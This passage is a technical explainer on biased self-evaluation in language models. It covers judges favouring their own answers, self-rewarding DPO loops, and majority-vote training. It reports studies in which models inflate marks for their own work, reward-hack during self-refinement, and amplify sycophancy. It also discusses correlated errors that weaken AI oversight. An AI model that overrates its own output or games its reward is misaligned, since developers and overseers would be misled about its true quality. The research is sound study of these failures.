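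$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{rate of wrongly passing its own failures}}{\text{rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator excludes models from the judge's own family, since the judge may favour them too.

On IFEval, pairwise comparison produced clearly more self-preference than rubrics or direct scores, which produced similar amounts. Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges can more easily identify and favour their own answer when it appears beside a rival. They ran this comparison of formats only with open-weight models (those anyone can download), so the results don't show how large the gap is for GPT-5 or Claude. Pairwise comparison made the judges in the *GenArena* tests more accurate, but a developer who adopts it for that reason may also get more self-preference.

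Objective criteria didn't remove the bias. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures at 20 times the rate for unrelated models. However, GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97 per cent of the time, and it passed other models' failures so rarely that even a modest error rate on its own failures could produce a huge ratio. GPT-5's bugs may also have been harder for any judge to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. Among the hardest programs the ratio was still about 14, so difficulty explains only part of it.

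They also studied HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with 48,562 grading criteria, many of which call for judgement. Here the standard was a majority vote of five judges from different model families. Relative to its usual strictness, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points too high. The two Llama models were less lenient with their own answers than with other models'. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals increased self-preference more than criteria about accuracy did.

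The same kind of five-family committee reduced self-preference on LiveCodeBench, but on IFEval the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. GPT-5's vote alone can't explain the remaining 4.2. A majority needs three of the five votes, so at least two other judges must have passed the same failing programs.

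### Why a judge favours its own answers

One proposed cause is self-recognition, in which a judge favours its own writing because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models better at identifying their own summaries also preferred them more. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognised its own program and 0.72 when it didn't. This is a correlation, so recognition need not be the cause. The judge may rate highly the same features that make a program look familiar.

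When Ansari and colleagues labelled each medical answer with the name of the model that wrote it, self-preference fell only slightly, by 0.09 places. Hiding names is therefore a weak safeguard, though a judge could still have recognised its own style when the names were hidden.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested the effect of authorship more directly. A model wrote a draft that broke an IFEval instruction, and a program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the error. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, where the draft appeared as its earlier reply. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation, without knowing who had written the draft.

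In Guey and Bougault's study of 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, models rejected 15.3 per cent of the good edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4 per cent. The gap of −5.1 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the study found no sign that models defended their own drafts. When they did reject a good edit to their own work, they almost always cited a supposed flaw in the edit. The comparison is rough because the other models' rejection rates ranged from 9 to 44 per cent. Guey and Bougault also caution that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. Their tasks had simple, checkable fixes, unlike the choice between two essays.

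Familiar wording is a second possible cause of self-preference. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that judges rated low-perplexity texts more favourably than human readers did. If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear when all the texts are equally familiar. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the quarter of outputs most familiar to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. On HealthBench it was 1.03, so little self-preference remained. Familiarity may account for more of the bias in prose than in code.

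A simpler cause is that a judge misses mistakes it would make itself. A model that treats a 20 per cent rise and a 20 per cent cut as cancelling out will use the same reasoning to check an answer of £96, and will approve it. The proxy results of Roytburg and colleagues fit this account well, because most of the apparent self-preference also appeared with other models' wrong answers. When the judge's own answer was the worse one, its votes were also, on average, about as uncertain when judging that answer as when judging the proxy.

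If blind spots are the main problem, more thorough checking should help. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first, and that models trained for long reasoning did so even less often. But Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results from step-by-step reasoning, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more. Pombal and colleagues found that higher reasoning settings didn't reduce the ratio for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

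This disagreement may come partly from differences in what the studies measured. Chen and colleagues counted how often a judge chose its own wrong answer, and that rate falls if reasoning makes the judge more accurate overall. The other two studies compared how the judge treated its own mistakes with how it treated other models' mistakes. Reasoning can reduce both kinds of error without changing the gap between them. A developer who wants fewer bad training examples would still benefit from the extra accuracy.

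### When one model writes every candidate

A judge shows self-preference in the strict sense when it favors its own answers over another model's. In self-evaluation, one model often writes all the candidates, so a uniform bonus for its own work goes to both sides of every comparison and cancels out, just as adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score leaves the predicted win probabilities unchanged. A preference for some features of its answers over others doesn't cancel out, and neither does a mistake in one candidate that the judge misses.

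Length is the best-known feature of this kind. Ansari and colleagues found that in the medical rankings, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for who had written it. Some of that may be a fair reward for detail, but they cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. Order effects, often called position bias, are easier to handle. Once the developer randomises the order, these effects mostly add noise and don't push the model towards a particular style.

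Using a different model as judge removes literal self-preference, but it catches more errors only if the new judge makes different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues used Krippendorff's α to measure how much judges' mistakes overlap. The statistic is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. They looked at criteria that every model's answer had failed, so the correct verdict was always "fail" and judges could agree beyond chance only by wrongly passing the same items. Among the largest judges of five families, α was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. The mistakes overlapped, though far from completely, and the IFEval figure rests on only 60 items.

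Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same overlap in the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match 33 per cent of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common. Larger, more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. When such models vote, they can form a majority for a wrong answer.

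Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If both are right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions, they should both be right on 64 per cent and share a wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so the expected agreement is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is about 0.42. CAPA itself uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, which give more information than their final choices. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes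 resembled their own, and that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. A developer who wants an independent judge may therefore have fewer good options among the strongest models.

Training data can create the same kind of relationship. Developers often train a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher", and may later use the teacher as a judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how such a judge favours students trained on its own output. The bias can also arise when the judge and the teacher are different models, if one descends from the other or both belong to the same family. Checking only whether the judge wrote the answer would miss all of these cases. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree through shared or model-written training data, and that there is no settled way to measure this.

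## Training a model on its own pairwise verdicts

A model trained on a biased judge's verdicts may produce more of what the judge overrates and still improve overall. Whether its true quality rises or falls depends on how the judge's errors are distributed across good and bad answers, and a short formula can express this relationship precisely.

### One round of the loop

Each round of self-rewarding training has four steps.

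1. The current model writes several candidates for each prompt.
2. The same model judges them, either by comparing them two at a time or by giving each one a mark.
3. A script turns the verdicts into pairs of a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It usually takes the best and the worst candidate and throws the pair away if they tie.
4. DPO training makes the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

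The updated model then writes and judges the responses in the next round. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* applies the same loop to mathematics one reasoning step at a time, so each pair contains two possible next steps instead of two whole solutions.

The judge's prompt often contains warnings about bias. A pairwise prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tells the model to ignore the order and the length of the answers. The model may not be able to do that, and the training loop has no step that checks whether it did.

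In step 4, training minimises the DPO formula with its sign reversed, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta^+ - \Delta^-\right]\right)$$

Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in log-probability, log(π_new/π_old), of the chosen and the rejected answer. Before training, the new and old models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.626 with β = 0.1, a common setting. With a small β, the loss can therefore still fall a lot if the model keeps changing in the same direction.

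### The idealised update

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derived this loss from a trade-off. Let q(y) be the judged quality of answer y. The ideal new model has the highest possible average q, minus a penalty for moving away from the old model:

$$\text{average } q \; - \; \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution, which for a single question is

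$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{q(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's probability grows or shrinks according to its judged quality, and β limits the size of the step. Rearranging gives q(y) = β log(π_new/π_old) + β log Z. Under Bradley–Terry, only the difference between two scores matters, so the Z term cancels, leaving the bracket in the DPO loss. The scores still have no fixed zero point, so adding five points to every answer's q doesn't change the update.

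Now let u(y) be the true quality of an answer, on the same scale as q. If β is large, so that the step is small, e^(q/β) is close to 1 + q/β, and each probability is multiplied by roughly

$$1 + \frac{q(y) - \bar{q}}{\beta}$$

where q̄ is the average judged quality of the current answers. Answers that the judge rates above average become more common and the rest become rarer. Multiplying by u and averaging gives the change in true quality:

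$$\Delta \bar{u} \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(u, q)}{\beta}$$

The covariance is positive if answers with high true quality also tend to get high marks. Writing judged quality as true quality plus bias, q = u + b, splits it into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar{u} \approx \frac{\text{Var}(u) + \text{Cov}(u, b)}{\beta}$$

Var(u) measures how much the candidates differ in true quality. It can't be negative, and it is zero if all of them are equally good, so the loop slows as the candidates become less diverse. Cov(u, b) depends on which answers the bias favours. A judge that adds two points to everything has a large bias but a covariance of zero, so it does no harm here. A bias that favours worse answers makes the covariance negative, but true quality falls only if the covariance is larger in magnitude than Var(u), so a fairly biased judge can still improve a model.

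Replacing u with q in the same formula gives the change in the judge's average mark, which is about Var(q)/β. This is positive whenever the marks differ, so under the idealised update the average mark rises whether the answers are getting better or worse.

### Three rounds with a biased judge

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a maths question. Forty per cent of its answers are short and correct, and the judge gives them q = 1. Twenty per cent are short and wrong, and the judge gives them q = 0. The other 40 per cent are long and wrong, but the judge gives them q = 1.2 because of their length. True quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1.

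In the first round, the three shares are multiplied by e¹ = 2.72, e⁰ = 1 and e^1.2 = 3.32. The results are 1.09, 0.20 and 1.33, which add up to 2.62, so correct answers now make up 1.09/2.62 = 41.6 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 40.0% | 41.6% | 39.1% | 35.1% |
| Short and wrong | 20.0% | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
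| Long and wrong | 40.0% | 50.8% | 58.3% | 64.0% |
| Average judged quality | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Judged minus true quality | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The judge applies the same rule throughout, but its verdicts raise the share of correct answers in the first round and lower it afterwards. At the start, short wrong answers hold the average mark down to 0.88. Correct answers score above that, so their share grows. One round later, most of the short wrong answers are gone and the average is 1.03. Correct answers now score below average, so their share begins to fall.

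The ratio of long wrong answers to correct ones starts at 1 and grows by a factor of e^0.2 = 1.22 each round, beginning with the first. The easy gains from removing obviously bad answers hide this growth. A developer who tested the model against an answer key after one round would find a real improvement and might reasonably decide to run ten more.

The small-step formula correctly predicts a gain in the first round, but it gives 4.8 points when the exact gain is 1.6. With β = 1, the step is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

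Real training differs from the idealised update in three ways. The formula adjusts each answer's probability separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so a preference for length learned from essays may also lengthen its answers in mathematics. The formula also covers every answer the model could give, while the developer samples only a handful, so an excellent but rare answer may never be sampled. Finally, the example keeps the judge fixed, but in self-rewarding training q can change every round, for better or worse.

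If the judge always prefers A to B, the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores is infinite, and the DPO loss keeps falling however far apart training pushes their probabilities. In practice developers stop early, so the length of training, as well as β, limits how far the model moves.

That limit also applies to only one round. Three rounds with β = 1, each starting from the latest model, move the probabilities exactly as far as one round with β = 1/3. This equivalence doesn't hold if the original model is kept as a frozen reference.

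### How much a model's own verdicts can add

Selection helps only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) studies this difference under the name generation-verification gap. It can be written as

$$\text{gap} = \text{average } u \text{ of selected answers} - \text{average } u \text{ of all answers}$$

A simple case shows how the judge's accuracy limits the gap. A model is right with probability p and writes two independent answers. When exactly one of them is right, the judge picks it with probability a. The selected answer is then right with probability p² + 2p(1−p)a, which makes the gap

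$$p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, a perfect judge adds 24 percentage points to its accuracy, and a judge that is right 70 per cent of the time adds 9.6. A judge no better than a coin toss adds nothing, and a worse one lowers the model's accuracy. The factor p(1−p) is again the variance of u, so a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong gains little even from a perfect judge.

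Here *a* is the judge's accuracy on pairs that the current model wrote, each with one right and one wrong answer. The judge's average score on some other set of pairs may be much higher. That score can also stay high while *a* falls, if training removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the ones the judge can't detect.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured relative gaps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for models of many sizes. When Qwen-1.5 models gave a direct multiple-choice verdict on each answer, the gap was +7.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, −6.1 for 14 billion, −2.3 for 32 billion and +4.6 for 72 billion. The 14-billion model would have done better without filtering its answers. When the models wrote out their reasoning before a yes-or-no verdict, all four gaps were positive, between 1.8 and 4.0. So whether self-selection helps can depend on how a developer asks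 for the verdict, and a larger model isn't always a safer choice.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had each model write several answers to a question and choose the best, then compared its choice with a random pick from the same answers. The tasks covered mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. In 54 of 56 tests, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random pick. The exceptions were small gains by Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on general knowledge.

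The absence of a significant gain doesn't prove that the gain is zero. The strongest models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4-turbo, chose slightly better than chance on nearly all the tasks. Jiang and colleagues also sampled answers to which the model assigned high probability, so many sets probably contained little variety. Their models date from 2024 or earlier. Hu and colleagues measured gains from pairwise selection with Qwen2-72B on programming problems, which shows that the advantage can be real when the task and the format suit the judge.

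The reward can even be the model's own confidence, with no judging prompt. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model. Substituting that into the idealised update gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, each round of training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives £96 as the answer to the coat question 60 per cent of the time and the correct answer, £100, the rest of the time. The share of £96 answers rises to 69 per cent after one round and about 84 per cent after two. If £100 had been the more common answer, the same arithmetic would have made the model more accurate. Training on majority votes works in much the same way.

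*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this process sharpening. Its argument for optimism is that a model may contain "hidden knowledge", meaning that its best answers have high self-reward but ordinary sampling seldom produces them. Training then makes those answers easier to reach. The argument depends on self-reward correlating with true quality. The paper infers from the success of earlier self-training methods that the two often correlate, but doesn't claim that they must.

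### Self-rewarding models in practice

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran the loop on Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They kept only judging examples whose scores agreed with human rankings, so people had some influence on the judge before the loop began.

The model then wrote four candidates per prompt and scored each one from 0 to 5 three times, averaging the scores to reduce noise. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates became the pair. The pairwise verdicts therefore came from these scores, and the judge never compared two answers directly. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training.

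| | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. GPT-4 decided the wins, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to be rated higher. Three of the researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same upward trend. The model's everyday answers therefore probably improved, but a comparison by three of the paper's own researchers is weak evidence about whether they improved as much as GPT-4's verdicts suggest.

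Mathematics scores fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the training prompts, which came mostly from everyday requests and had little to do with the benchmark. Still, the developers could not have judged the model's mathematical skill from its rising win rate.

The judge seemed to improve without any further training on judging. However, the test used the same human-written answers throughout, so it couldn't show how well the judge handled the answers its own updated weights were producing by then, which were more than twice as long as before. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could happen in their loop.

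*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train the judge as well. The same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a third role as "meta-judge", in which it compared two judgements of the same answer and chose the better one. DPO then trained the model to judge more like the chosen judgement. To keep answers from getting longer, the method chose the shortest answer among those with nearly the best scores and rejected the longest among those with nearly the worst.

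Over four rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. The same loop without a meta-judge reached 35.5 per cent. Average response length rose only slightly, from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. An outside judge isn't automatically better, since using a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model's marks instead of the model's own gave a lower win rate in the first round, 24.6 per cent against 27.9.

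The meta-judge, meanwhile, became more biased. After its first round of training, it preferred the judgement with the higher mark 98 per cent of the time, up from 63 per cent. When two judgements gave the same mark, it preferred whichever came first 88 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent. As a result, the judge learned to give higher marks. Its average mark for answers from the original, unchanged model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, an increase due entirely to the change in the judge, since the answers were no better than before.

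Scores clustered near the top of the scale leave less room to tell a good answer from a very good one, which *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* names as a limit on further progress. If every answer's score had risen equally, the rise would have cancelled out when answers were paired. The judge was trained only in the first two of the four rounds, and its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the final model still beat the version without a meta-judge. Answers can evidently improve for a few rounds even when the judge is visibly biased.

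### SERL and the reward for consistency

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise verdicts throughout, without any human-written answers or examples of judging. The model, Qwen3-8B, wrote four candidates per prompt and compared every pair twice in each order. A candidate's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Counting wins gives a ranking even when the verdicts contain cycles.

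The judge got its own reward, +1 for each verdict that agreed with the overall ranking and −1 for each that didn't. That ranking came from the judge's other verdicts, so the reward measures only consistency. Training on it should reduce noise, which makes q a more reliable record of what the judge prefers, but it doesn't correct b, because a judge with a fixed bias can earn full reward.

Ou and colleagues left out the usual KL penalty, so no term in the reward penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. They did add two safeguards, the swapped order and a length rule. The length rule counted a comparison only if the two answers differed in length by less than about 20 per cent, and it gave a larger reward to a shorter winner.

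A few dozen training steps raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.4 to 59.9 per cent. The trained model also beat the original in 62.8 per cent of comparisons on news summaries and 61.5 per cent on stories. The AlpacaEval win rate rose only to 54.5 per cent without the consistency reward and to 54.0 without the swapped order, which also left the judge increasingly favouring whichever answer came second. Summaries grew past 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) without the length rule, compared with about 600 with it.

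Even with the rule, the stories were 21 per cent longer than the original model's. GPT-4o judged the comparisons for summaries and stories, and GPT-4 Turbo, from the same developer, provided a second check on the summaries. Their similar verdicts are weak support because models tend to make many of the same errors. Human readers might confirm the gain, but *SERL* reports no human evaluation.

A crude outside measure can be a worse guide for training than the model's own verdicts, even when it is based on human text. For comparison, Ou and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to maximise ROUGE-L, a form of ROUGE, against human-written summaries. Its summaries shrank to about a fifth of the length of SERL's, and GPT-4o preferred SERL's in 99 per cent of comparisons.

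### Rising marks and flat quality in repeated revision

Some of the clearest measurements of drift come from self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. The model's weights don't change, but it still uses its own judgement to decide what to keep. An experimenter can have people grade every version.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, over as many as ten revisions. They measured self-bias as G, the gap between the average judged quality of the revisions and their average true quality. One task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, marked from −25 to 0. Most of the tests used an automatic comparison with reference translations instead of human marks, but a graduate student also marked the initial and final versions of 50 Yoruba passages. Measured against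 the student's marks, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations showed no measurable improvement. GPT-3.5-Turbo's bias rose from 19.6 to 21.9, where the maximum possible was 25.

One Yoruba sentence shows how this happens. It was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do, but in GPT-4's translation, healthy rats developed the disease. Both GPT-4 and the human marker gave the translation −11. GPT-4 then changed "at this point" to "currently" and later to "presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but it didn't correct the mistake about diabetes. After two revisions the human mark was still −11, while GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect 0.

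Part of the growth probably comes from the procedure. Xu and colleagues accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. If the scores contain random error, keeping the higher of the two raises the surviving score even when both versions are equally good. Even a judge with no preference for its own writing would therefore show some inflation under this rule.

Self-refinement did improve results on a more mechanical task, writing a text that uses about 30 given words. GPT-3.5-Turbo included all the words in only 2 per cent of its first attempts and in about 20 per cent after five revisions. The model's estimate of its own progress rose much faster, and the real gains then stopped. Missing words are easy to find when there are many, but once only one or two are left, the model tends to overlook them and rate the text as complete. The invented judge above similarly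 runs out of obvious mistakes to remove.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) chose a task with no such check. They had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revise 23 personal essays by college applicants five times each, with the same model acting as author and judge. Human annotators with a humanities background, three per essay, scored every version by the same rubric without seeing the earlier drafts.

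With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last revision. The judge and the human raters agreed on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. For depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one revision or fell.

When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 marked the essays one at a time, without the earlier conversation, its marks stayed close to those of humans, so sharing weights wasn't enough to cause the gap between model and human marks. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, even if one of them saw more than before. It was widest when both had seen the same three drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

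Giving the judge a clean context is therefore an easy precaution, at least for revision within a conversation. It can't offer the same protection in self-rewarding training, where the judge normally sees only one prompt and its candidate responses, and the bias reaches the writer through the weights. GPT-4 showed less drift than GPT-3.5. It scored the middle drafts higher than the human raters did, but the human scores rose again towards the end. With two models and 23 essays, the difference between the models is only weak evidence that stronger models drift less.

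### When repeated training changes nothing

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's biases grow each time it learns from its own output, and found that they usually don't. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, like pressing a lift button that is already lit.

They gave each model one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious belief in luck, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, a habit of giving harmful advice, or a gushing mysticism they call "bliss". They then trained each new model on text from the one before, for several cycles. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed its trait, from 1 to 100, and a run counted as amplification if the score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later.

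In one version, the original model learned from its predecessor's chat answers by supervised fine-tuning. Most traits stayed level or faded. A few runs amplified luck, bliss or sycophancy, but the effect was fragile. Luck grew when Roe and colleagues created the trait with 24 examples, but had almost vanished by the sixth cycle when they used 26. With the same seed model and new random numbers, the growth in luck recurred in none of ten repeats, and the growth in sycophancy recurred in five of ten. With plenty of data, bliss held steady for 20 cycles.

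Training on free-form documents gave similar results, with amplification in 12 of 270 trials. Bliss and harmful advice both grew in some runs with 30 documents per cycle, but not when Roe and colleagues raised the number to 50. Growth usually came with a loss of coherence, and the luckiest model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

These results fit the idealised update. Fine-tuning on a model's unfiltered answers involves no judge, so q is the same for every answer and its covariance with anything is zero. The next model should therefore match the last, apart from sampling noise. Roe and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the claim that training a model on its own text amplifies biases by itself, but they provide little evidence about what happens when someone selects the text first.

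Their DPO experiments come closer to selection. The chosen answers came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always preferred the latest version, and no judge assessed quality. In effect, an answer's q was higher the more the newest model favoured it relative to the original model, so the signal consisted entirely of bias.

When each cycle continued from the latest weights, the luck and bliss traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. GPT-4o-mini still scored the models as fairly coherent, though their sentences became very short. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception was with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

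The self-rewarding loop resembles the version of Roe and colleagues' experiment that amplified traits, because Yuan and colleagues and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* both started each round from the previous round's model. Their judges assessed quality, however, so quality also influenced training, which it did not in Roe and colleagues' experiments. Roe and colleagues also used small datasets, 12 test questions per trait, and only Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. They recommend limiting the number of DPO cycles that build on one another, and watching for traits that raters tend to reward, such as excessive agreement or positivity.

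## Majority votes as a test of correctness

Training on majority votes works only if agreement is good evidence of correctness. The classic argument that it can be comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem concerns an odd number of voters, n, who face a question with two possible answers. Each voter is right with probability p, and one voter's mistakes have no bearing on another's. The majority is then right with probability

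$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The sum covers every outcome in which more than half of the voters are right. For nine voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, it comes to about 73 per cent, and for 99 such voters to about 98 per cent. If p is below a half, the same formula makes a large majority almost certainly wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* applies the formula to a model's repeated answers, assuming that each one is independently right more than half the time. (With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes, as £100 did with four out of ten.)

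Voters who tend to make the same mistakes add less information. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the average of n votes is only as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Nine votes with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry roughly the information of 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. A thousand such votes are worth barely two, because the formula never gives more than 1/ρ. The shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured limit a panel of different models in this way.

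### Votes from a single model

When one model casts all the votes, the correlation comes less obviously from differences between questions. Attempts at the coat question are independent of each other because each uses fresh random numbers. But they all have the same chance of being right, which may be high for one question and low for the next.

Suppose a model answers questions with two possible answers. Each attempt is right 80 per cent of the time on 70 per cent of the questions, but only 30 per cent of the time on the other 30 per cent. The average accuracy of an attempt is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, or 65 per cent.

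| Votes per question | Accuracy on the easier 70% | Accuracy on the harder 30% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 69.2% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Unlimited voting raises accuracy only five points above the 65 per cent average. A developer who knew only that average might put it into Condorcet's formula and expect nine votes to reach 83 per cent, and a thousand to be almost always right. Unlimited voting even does slightly worse than nine votes, because a small vote on a harder question sometimes comes out right by luck, while an unlimited vote gives the same wrong verdict every time.

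Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. The population majority is the answer that the model would give most often over unlimited attempts. Let V be the chance that a vote among m attempts picks something else. On a two-way question, the vote's error rate is V if the population majority is right and 1 − V if it is wrong. They also show that

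$$V \leq e^{-2m(p - 1/2)^2}$$

More attempts shrink V quickly, unless p is close to a half. On the harder questions above, p is 0.3, so a vote among 32 attempts is wrong at least 92 per cent of the time. Adding attempts does not correct the vote on the 30 per cent of questions where the population majority is wrong.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the majority vote as a training signal. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on a test's questions without using the correct answers. Each pass over a question has four steps.

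1. The model writes 64 answers.
2. A script takes the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The script picks 32 of the answers and updates the weights to make the rewarded ones more likely.

Each pass takes a new majority vote over the updated model's answers, so the labels can change during training. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes over MATH-500 and 80 over AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American mathematics competition.

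For the update they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each reward with the average for its group and divides the difference by the group's spread. If a fraction f of the answers match the pseudo-label, each matching answer gets a boost of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

as Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* The boost is 0.5 when 80 per cent of the answers agree and 2 when only 20 per cent do. An answer from a weak majority, which is more likely to be wrong, therefore gets a stronger push. If all the answers agree, the boost is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

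The idealised update from the previous section reinforces a false majority. Suppose a model answers the coat question with £96 in 45 per cent of its attempts and with £100, the right answer, in 35 per cent. With a reward of 1 and β = 1, each round multiplies the share of £96 by e ≈ 2.72 and then rescales all the shares to add up to 1.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
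| £96 (wrong) | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |
| £100 (right) | 35% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Other answers | 20% | 11% | 5% | 2% |

A lead of ten points was enough to produce this effect. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that rewarding a model for matching its most probable answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

### The gains from TTRL

In practice the method often helped a great deal. Zuo and colleagues report the following accuracies before and after training on each test.

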